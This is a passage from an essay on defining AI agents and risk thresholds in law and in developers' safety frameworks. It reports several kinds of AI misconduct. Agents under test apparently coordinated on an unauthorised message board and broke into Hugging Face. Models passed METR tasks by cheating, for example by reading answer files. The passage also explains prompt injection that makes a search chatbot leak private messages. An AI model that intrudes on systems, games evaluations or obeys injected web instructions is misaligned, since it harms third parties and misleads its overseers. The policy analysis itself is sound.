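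Interface wants users to keep some liability at Level 5, since without it they might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It also concedes that nobody has a good way to measure the levels yet. An agent's autonomy depends on its model, its tools and how people supervise it, so the same product can belong at different levels in two offices.

Some scales of automation use the word "autonomous" only for systems that may not exist yet. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, describes a fully automated system as one that can perform its whole mission without outside intervention. It reserves "autonomous" for a further level, at which a system can change its own goals or intended field of use without outside control. Nannini and colleagues regard that level as science fiction. A law on "autonomous agents" that adopted the standard's vocabulary might therefore cover no product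 on the market.

*Mind The Gap* rejects scales of autonomy on the grounds that moving from a single answer to a repeated loop is a difference in kind. The difference is real, and an engineer can check for it, but two agents with the same loop can pose very different risks. One might ask a person for approval before every command, while the other runs 500 commands overnight without asking. A regulator could use the loop to decide whether a system is an agent, and the number and type of unapproved actions to decide how strict the duties should be.

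A single scale also hides differences between systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles each agent on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. In this invented example, each dimension has a score from 0 to 5.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
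|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxi | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Research assistant | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |

The totals are equal, but the taxi needs crash tests and the research assistant doesn't. A law that used only the total would treat them alike. Using the whole profile would be more accurate but require four measurements and a rule for combining them, so legislators may prefer to use only the one or two dimensions that matter for a particular duty. Efficacy is probably the most important for preventing accidents, and generality for deciding whether test results in one field help predict performance in another.

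Any cut-off also creates a safe harbour just below it, where a system avoids the duties. *Mind The Gap* warns that if regulators define agentic AI as Levels 4 and 5 of a scale, they will exempt Level 3 agents, which use one model to plan and carry out several steps but don't persist afterwards. These agents already have the loop and the tools that create the risk. (The levels here are not the same as Interface's, so "Level 3" means little unless a text says whose scale it uses.)

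Interface sees an advantage in the same effect. If Level 5 agents carry stricter duties, developers might build Level 3 or 4 agents with approval steps for financial transactions, which would make them safer. Both views can be right, depending on what a developer has to change to fall below the threshold. Adding a real approval step reduces the danger, but deleting an agent's memory after each task may hardly reduce it, since an agent can do a lot of damage in one task.

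Approval steps can also become a formality. If an agent asks a person to approve 300 actions an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. A definition that exempts agents with "human approval" should therefore specify what the person sees and how long she has to decide. Otherwise, developers will be able to exempt their agents just by adding an approval button.

### What a system can do and what it may do

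If a definition describes an agent as "capable of acting without human approval", "capable" could refer to ability, access or permission. People say that an agent "can't" make payments when the model isn't good enough to complete a payment form, when it has no bank details, or when someone has told it not to pay for anything.

Permission is the least reliable of the three for a safety rule. Suppose a company gives a coding agent the password to its customer database and instructs it never to use the password. The model processes this instruction as text and may fail to follow it. *Mind The Gap* contrasts such instructions with access controls outside the model, which block an action whatever text the model produces. Nannini and colleagues also think the limits on an agent's privileges should be outside the model. A law that classified this agent by its instructions rather than its access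 would treat it as harmless, even though it could still open the database.

For rules about fraud or trespass, permission matters more, and an agent may need it from more than one party. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit by a large online marketplace against the developer of an AI agent that browses the web. The agent used customers' accounts, with their consent, to reach password-protected pages, and the marketplace alleged that the agent disguised itself as a human visitor. In a preliminary ruling, a district court rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter the site. The court's order against the developer is on hold during an appeal. If the ruling survives, an agent could be on a site unlawfully even if it has the ability, the access and its user's authority.

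The AI AGENT Act would give registered agents a separate way to access large platforms. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address agents that take over a user's browser and interact with the platform as if they were the user. The same software might therefore have rights under the Act when it uses the separate access route but be trespassing when it works through a user's browser.

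### Five cases

In Warner's press release, an AI agent makes decisions and acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules in pursuit of a defined goal". This is much broader than the definition in *Mind The Gap*, which requires planning, several steps and minimal human intervention. The table applies both definitions to a thermostat, a scripted bot that reorders printer ink when two cartridges are left, a chatbot that can search the web, a coding agent that fixes bugs and tests its own work, and a group of coding agents in which one assigns tasks to the others.

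| Case | Warner's press release | *Mind The Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, if switching on the heating is a decision | No, because it doesn't plan |
| Scripted bot | Yes | No, because someone else wrote the plan |
| Chatbot with search | Probably | Only if it plans and runs several searches |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, unless a person approves each command |
| Group of coding agents | Yes, but it is unclear whether the group or each member is the agent | Yes, with the same uncertainty |

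The press release's definition doesn't distinguish between the cases, so it would be useless for deciding which systems need special care. A court might exclude the thermostat because nobody calls it artificial intelligence, but the definition requires only "a system". The other definition classifies the first two cases more sensibly. The scripted bot could still waste a lot of money if a faulty sensor kept reporting an empty printer, but ordinary testing would probably find this, because the bot can do only one thing.

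The chatbot is the hardest case because it can leak private data even if it only searches and reads the web. Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant for AI systems, a trick known as prompt injection. If such a page causes the chatbot to open a web address that includes the user's private messages, whoever owns that address receives them. This can happen in a single search, so a rule meant to protect private data shouldn't depend on how many steps a system takes.

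The number of steps matters more for accidents. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it completes 10 steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Real agents correct some mistakes and make others that are worse than average. Still, the chance of finishing without error declines smoothly as steps are added, so it provides no basis for choosing how many steps "multiple" should mean.

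### Counting agents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was testing, raises the question of what counts as one agent. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the intruder as "an OpenAI agent" that used two of the company's models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of a later investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

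Some of the difference may be due to what people knew at the time, but the number also depends on what they count. Counting models gives two, and counting the companies responsible gives one. Counting running copies gives about 700, or more than 1,200 if copies that only exchanged messages are included. Blycha and colleagues use a definition that covers both copies of an agent and "a system composed of several AI agents acting together", so they could count every copy and the group as well.

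The incident is also hard to classify under definitions that reserve "agentic AI" for a coordinated group. The European Data Protection Supervisor's definition requires something that directs the other agents. The 1,200 agents shared a message board, which let them coordinate but didn't direct them, so it isn't clear that they would qualify.

Many rules can be applied without counting agents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over this and other alleged attacks. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state accuses the company of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That claim doesn't depend on whether 1 agent or 700 broke in. The AI AGENT Act also avoids counting agents when it sets fines, because it treats each affected user as a separate violation.

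How agents are counted matters when a duty has a threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any agent that takes more than 50 actions without approval. A developer could split a job that needs 600 actions among 20 copies of an agent, so that each takes 30. The rule would not cover any of the copies, although together they do what it was written to control. The rule could prevent this by counting the total actions of all copies that one operator runs on the same task.

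Delegation raises the same question. The AI AGENT Act's June draft bars an agent from transferring its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user has expressly agreed. If a shopping agent divides a search among five copies of itself, whether it needs the user's consent may depend on whether "operated by another entity" also applies to "agent". If it does, copies run by the same provider need no consent. Otherwise, the user might have to approve each copy, which would be tedious and wouldn't protect her much. The draft could say directly that copies run by the same provider count as one agent.

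Treating several agents as one works less well across companies. A traveller's agent and an airline's agent may exchange hundreds of messages to produce one booking, but they act for parties who want different prices. The legal meaning of "agent" helps here because it focuses on whom each agent acts for. This distinction matters even more if the agents of two competing shops agree to keep prices high. Price-fixing normally requires an agreement between separate businesses, so a law that treated the cooperating agents as one would make the offence harder to prove.

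## Risk levels that AI developers define for themselves

AI companies also write definitions that apply only to themselves. In a safety framework, a company describes a level of dangerous ability, explains what evidence would show that a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards it will then apply. The company therefore defines when its own commitments take effect. The wording can also matter to other companies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

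### The current wordings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's system cards label CB-1 and CB-2. The policy has another level for AI that automates research.

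| Level | What the model can do | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Apply safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Apply safeguards during development too |
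| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filter dangerous requests, control access and protect the model from theft |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
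| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress | Log all critical development work, research stronger security and test models for hidden goals |

None of these definitions includes a test score. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each level. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but it is harder for outsiders to repeat.

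OpenAI's Critical level also depends on what counts as "many" systems and how "hardened" they must be. Anthropic's footnotes define CB-2 more precisely. The test is whether a model could do for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This fixed comparison is useful because, if Anthropic compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model reaching the level.

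Each company also chooses which dangers to define levels for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest cyber level without reaching any of Anthropic's levels.

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that this was partly because the company saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow by itself. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the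 right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first have to confirm and publicly acknowledge the change.

### How a revision can change the answer

Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress as two normal years' progress in one year. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so progress has doubled when an 81-fold gain takes one year. To qualify, the new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

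Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, was less clear, describing AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April it ruled that reading out. The choice made a large difference. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they greatly overestimated the benefit, Anthropic would easily have passed a productivity threshold of two. METR, however, estimated that benchmark scores were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

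A revision in July addressed the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without the tools, but they brought it back to normal. The tools have doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, but nobody observes any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel out. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. But the company would still depend heavily on AI for its research, so it would need some of the same safeguards. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

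Anthropic also rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. Under the earlier wording, which it used in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for rare experts. Two weeks later, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't reached CB-2.

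The old wording might have produced a different answer. It required the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas the new wording requires damage at least comparable to it. Anthropic loosened this condition but made another stricter. It could have made the revision easier to judge by classifying the same model under both wordings and publishing the results.

### Treating a model as dangerous

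Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level. Its models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into test systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model launched in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

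A developer that classifies a model as a precaution is claiming that it can't exclude the ability with enough confidence, and that applying the safeguards is better than waiting. It isn't claiming that the model has the ability, or even that it probably does. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm and releasing a High model without them does 50. If p is the probability that the model is High, the safeguards are worth applying when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. A developer that weighs the harms this way would give the same label to a model that is 3% likely to be High and one that is 90% likely.

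People easily lose this distinction when they repeat the label. Axios wrote that ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, "did indeed rate 'high'" for biological risk, but OpenAI had given it that rating as a precaution too.

Astra went through both kinds of classification. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor the model's reasoning in training and testing so that staff could interrupt risky actions. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra, by then called GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. Two days later it began a limited release and reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

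The precaution was useful because the controls started more than three weeks before OpenAI reached a conclusion. In September, the company made the stronger claim that Astra met the definition, which could be disproved by showing that Astra can't do what the definition describes. Its August claim that it couldn't rule this out would be much harder to refute, because it depends on what evidence the company had and how much certainty it wanted.

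In February, OpenAI could no longer rule out that a model's cyber ability was High, and in September it concluded that a model's cyber ability was Critical. The seven months between those decisions don't measure how quickly the ability grew.

As tests get worse at ruling out a risk level, a company may also end up treating every new model as High as a precaution, and the label then no longer helps it decide which models need more attention. Anthropic faced a similar problem in February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its research threshold but admitted that such judgments were becoming "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Because this duty depended on a simpler comparison, Anthropic could carry it out without first deciding whether a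 model had reached the research threshold.

### How to score cheating

Even when a company uses a measurement, the result can depend on a scoring rule that the definition doesn't mention. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it didn't.

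In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. It completes 6 properly, fails 6, and passes the other 8 by cheating, for example by reading the answers from a file it wasn't supposed to open. If METR counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 30% and its horizon is below 32 hours. If METR counts cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 32 hours. If METR discards the 8 runs with cheating, the model succeeds in 6 of 12, or 50%, and its horizon is exactly 32 hours.

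METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure shouldn't be taken literally. But if a framework set a risk level at 40 hours, about a working week, whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached it would still depend on the scoring rule.

How developers should score a test run in which the model cheats depends on what the risk level is for. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do a week of research, so a level about automated research should count cheating as failure. A level about escaping human control should probably count some of the same runs as evidence of danger, because it is partly meant to detect whether a model finds forbidden ways to reach a goal. Developers should therefore choose the scoring rule when they write the level, before they know what result it will give.

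### A panel to recognise AGI

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft, its largest early investor, excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work". The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. This test would be easier to apply, but OpenAI could pass it with a very profitable advertising business even if its systems couldn't do most human work.

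In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. A neutral judge was useful to both companies because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist.

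The panel could decide what counted as AGI under the contract, but its decision wouldn't settle what AGI is. Hart compared this kind of authority to an official scorer's in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but players can still say he made a mistake, because he is supposed to apply a scoring rule. If the game had no such rule, whatever he said would be correct. The companies' announcement didn't include the panel's criteria, so outsiders would have had little basis for saying that its verdict was wrong.

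The clause has been much less important since the companies amended their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, so a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would no longer end them.

Unlike OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a developer's safety framework has no second party that can challenge how its terms are applied. The people whom a dangerous model might harm have the strongest interest in a strict definition, but they aren't a party to the framework and can't demand that a panel review the developer's judgment.

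### What the developer knows and what outsiders can check

The main argument for letting developers define their own risk levels is that they know more about their models. They have unreleased models and internal measurements, and their staff use both every day. They can also correct a bad definition quickly, as Anthropic did when it issued four revisions between April and July 2026. The objection is that companies have a reason to set the levels high, because they save money and time if their models stay below them. Companies also have reasons not to understate risk, since a dangerous model can sound impressive to customers and a company selling shares may be liable for hiding a risk.

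Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these judgments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR (2026) expected the company to change its public report after the review.

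In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Brinsa writes that Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one set of figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

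The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's later estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data fit either answer. People who knew the evidence also disagreed, which lets a company defend whichever answer suits it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold hadn't been crossed by July. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's later report as evidence that it had been crossed by November.

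On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Counting expectations lets Anthropic act before the acceleration appears in test scores, which lag behind the research. It also makes the decision harder to check, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration to expect.

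Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a risk report covers models past this threshold and redacts so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officers or governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request a review even if they don't, but it hadn't done so for the August report when thezvi discussed it. The policy bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in Anthropic.

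Outside review has limits even when the reviewer is independent. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated for 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors go faster too. That is a serious reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold the company's verdict under its own definition or how close the decision was, since neither would tell a competitor much about how to train a model.

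METR could tell the public that the August report understated the acceleration, which outsiders could not have known from the public version. But it couldn't change the classification or make Anthropic adopt a clearer threshold. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, suggests another use for reviewers. A reviewer with access to several companies could apply each company's levels to the others' models and check whether a model that one company considers safe to release would need stronger safeguards at another.

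## Who may fix a definition, and how the choice is justified

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's duties for frontier models begin at 10^26. Studies of usage, purpose or scaling laws can show that some thresholds are far too high or too low, but they don't produce either exact number. Companies need a single figure to comply with, so someone has to choose one from the wide range that remains.

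### Why have a line, and why this one

Most democracies let people vote at 18, though nobody thinks a person becomes competent to vote on that birthday. There is still good reason to have a fixed age, because officials would otherwise have to judge each person's competence. When southern US states used literacy tests for this, officials applied them in ways that kept Black citizens from voting.

That reason doesn't favour 18 over 17 or 19, and would support a voting age of 40 just as well. A defence of 18 has to add another reason, such as that the state can conscript people at that age. This was a main argument when the United States lowered its voting age from 21 in 1971. Austria has let people vote at 16 since 2007, which is also a reasonable choice.

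Many arguments for compute thresholds support having a threshold but not setting it at a particular number. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, list several practical reasons to limit duties to certain models, such as sparing small companies and giving everyone a clear rule. They warn against confusing these reasons with a claim that other models pose no systemic risk. The reasons are good, but a threshold of 10^24 or 10^27 would give an equally clear rule.

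The case for a particular compute threshold depends on what the rule is for. In late 2023, American and European officials had roughly the same models in view but chose thresholds a factor of ten apart. President Biden's executive order set its threshold above the compute of every existing model, which suited a duty to report on the next generation. The EU's negotiators chose one that the European Commission expected to cover GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

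Even when a definition's purpose is clear, several thresholds are usually acceptable. Suppose the errors a threshold causes would do 62 units of harm at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 at 10^25, 61 at 2 × 10^25 and 140 at 10^26. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 10 units, nobody can say which of the first three is best, and legislators may as well choose 10^25 because it is easy to remember. Choosing 10^26 would be a mistake, and they couldn't excuse it by saying that every threshold is arbitrary.

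An arbitrary line is therefore defensible if judging each case separately would be worse and neighbouring figures would work about as well. It also matters that nobody chose the figure to spare or catch a particular company. But a compute threshold is harder to defend than a voting age. A 17-year-old can't change her age, and if the rule wrongly excludes her, she only has to wait a year. A developer, however, can choose to train a dangerous model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model will stay below the EU's line unless someone trains it further. A compute threshold needs some way to correct such mistakes.

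### Bumblebees as fish

Legislators can also define a familiar word in an unusual way. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that a state commission could consider four bumblebee species for protection because they count as fish under the law.

California's Endangered Species Act protects any native "bird, mammal, fish, amphibian, reptile, or plant". The act doesn't define "fish", but the code that contains it does, and since 1969 that definition has included molluscs, crustaceans, amphibians and invertebrates. Bees are invertebrates, and in 2018 conservation groups petitioned to have some of them listed under the act. The commission made those bees candidates for listing, and almond growers and other farm groups sued. The trial court agreed with the farmers that the definition of fish covers only invertebrates that live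 in the sea.

The California Court of Appeal accepted that the definition was ambiguous on this point and looked at its history. In 1980 the commission had listed the Trinity bristle snail, which lives on land. When the legislature passed the present Act in 1984, it kept the existing listings. The Act therefore already protected a land invertebrate, which could only have qualified as a fish. The judges also followed a rule that courts should read conservation laws liberally.

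The farmers also had serious evidence. The 1984 bill originally named invertebrates separately, and the legislature deleted the word. A Senate committee wrote in its analysis that the bill excluded all invertebrates, but the appeal court dismissed this statement as a mistake. The Act lists amphibians separately, which would be unnecessary if "fish" already included them. California's Supreme Court declined to review the case, but the Chief Justice explained that the denial neither endorsed nor rejected the ruling, and noted that the legislature could clarify the law.

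The judges treated "fish" as a term of art, so its everyday meaning mattered little, and the ruling makes no claim about biology. But the stipulated definition didn't settle the case by itself. The judges still had to use past practice and the law's purpose to decide what "invertebrate" meant in it.

In *Bond*, the case about chemicals on a doorknob, the US Supreme Court let the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" limit a statutory definition. One difference is that *Bond* was a criminal prosecution, whereas the California case was about which species a commission could put on a public list. A farmer can see from the list that it includes a bumblebee, without having to work out that the law classifies the bee as a fish.

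### Limits on what a definition can stipulate

One of the main limits on stipulating a definition is that people must have fair notice of what the law covers. A numerical threshold meets this requirement well if the law also says which operations count. In the United States, the rule against vague criminal laws also protects people from selective enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it let the police decide what was good enough. A criminal law about "highly capable models" could face the same objection, which an arbitrary numerical threshold would avoid.

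A precise definition can still be unfair, but American courts are lenient about this in economic regulation. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treated some cable television systems differently depending on whether the buildings they served had the same owner. It was enough that Congress could have had a rational reason for the distinction. The Court recognised that any such line will separate some people whose claims are almost equally strong.

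EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a rule has to suit its aim and go no further than necessary. The Court of Justice gives legislators a lot of discretion and usually intervenes only when a measure is manifestly inappropriate. A systemic-risk threshold of 10^20 FLOP might be manifestly inappropriate. It would be clear, but a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reaches it in about three days, so the threshold would impose systemic-risk duties on students. The same threshold would be easier to defend if the only duty were to fill in a one-page form.

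### How the EU scheme works

The arbitrary number in the EU AI Act matters less because the Act uses it only as a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines elsewhere as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as models improve. Hacker and colleagues object that a model could lose its classification when better ones appear, even though its risks and uses haven't changed.

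To make the standard usable, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

The provider can then try to rebut the presumption. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, when the largest models have used more than ten times as much. With its notification, it could submit test results showing that the model is far less capable than the leading models. The burden of proof is on the company, but it has a better case than a company at 10^26, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company's duties continue while the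 Commission decides, and the Commission has to let the company respond before rejecting its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the company has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The European Commission doesn't accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the category. Hacker and colleagues argue instead that a model must actually present systemic risk as well as have high-impact capabilities, so a model with near-perfect safeguards might not qualify. Their reading fits the Act's separate definition of systemic risk, but the Commission's is safer because, like Executive Order 14110, it keeps models with good safeguards under the rules. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the Court of Justice could still prefer Hacker and colleagues' reading.

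An arbitrary number is easier to defend when it only decides who has to produce evidence. But rebuttal corrects only one kind of error, because a provider whose dangerous model falls below the threshold has no reason to report it. The Act covers such models by letting the Commission designate them, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. The guidelines, published two weeks before these rules began to apply in August 2025, explain designation but give no example.

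The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it bases its enforcement on its own guidelines. A provider that relies on a different reading therefore takes a risk, even if that reading turns out to be right. The provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, where the Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.

### The case for designating ESM3

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that this leaves out a model with serious risks. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 fills in the rest. This can help researchers design vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make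 four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and that no experiment has tested them. Other researchers they cite think such tools are unlikely to add much risk in practice.

The Act doesn't make clear whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model. It requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters usually qualify, and ESM3's smallest version has 1.4 billion. Another gives text, audio, images and video as examples of the content such models generate. In its guidelines, the European Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it doesn't meet this criterion, although the guidelines allow exceptions.

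Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to treat a model that does many different tasks within biology as general-purpose, and then designate it. They point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. They also want the Commission to revise its guidelines. A slower alternative is to amend the Act so that a model can be designated without being general-purpose.

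Their figures for compute need correcting. They report that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. But they also say that its developer trained it on 771 billion tokens, and the usual formula then gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The smallest version worries them most because anyone can download it, yet it is probably below the Commission's criterion on compute as well as language. It could still be dangerous, but the case for designating it depends almost entirely on what it can do.

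The legal argument for treating protein models as general-purpose under the AI Act is weaker than the one for treating bumblebees as fish under California law. California's legislature had put the word "invertebrate" in its definition of fish, whereas the AI Act has no clause that makes protein models general-purpose. Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences is some evidence, but it could refer to general-purpose models that also handle such sequences. The Commission would also have to show that a protein model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the best general-purpose models. Designation would be quick but open to challenge in court, so if legislators want the Act to cover these models, they should amend it.

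### Delegation in the United States

In the United States, Congress often writes a broad definition and leaves an agency to make it more precise. It can also hand over much of the choice, an arrangement lawyers call express delegation. For example, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, cite a pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one.

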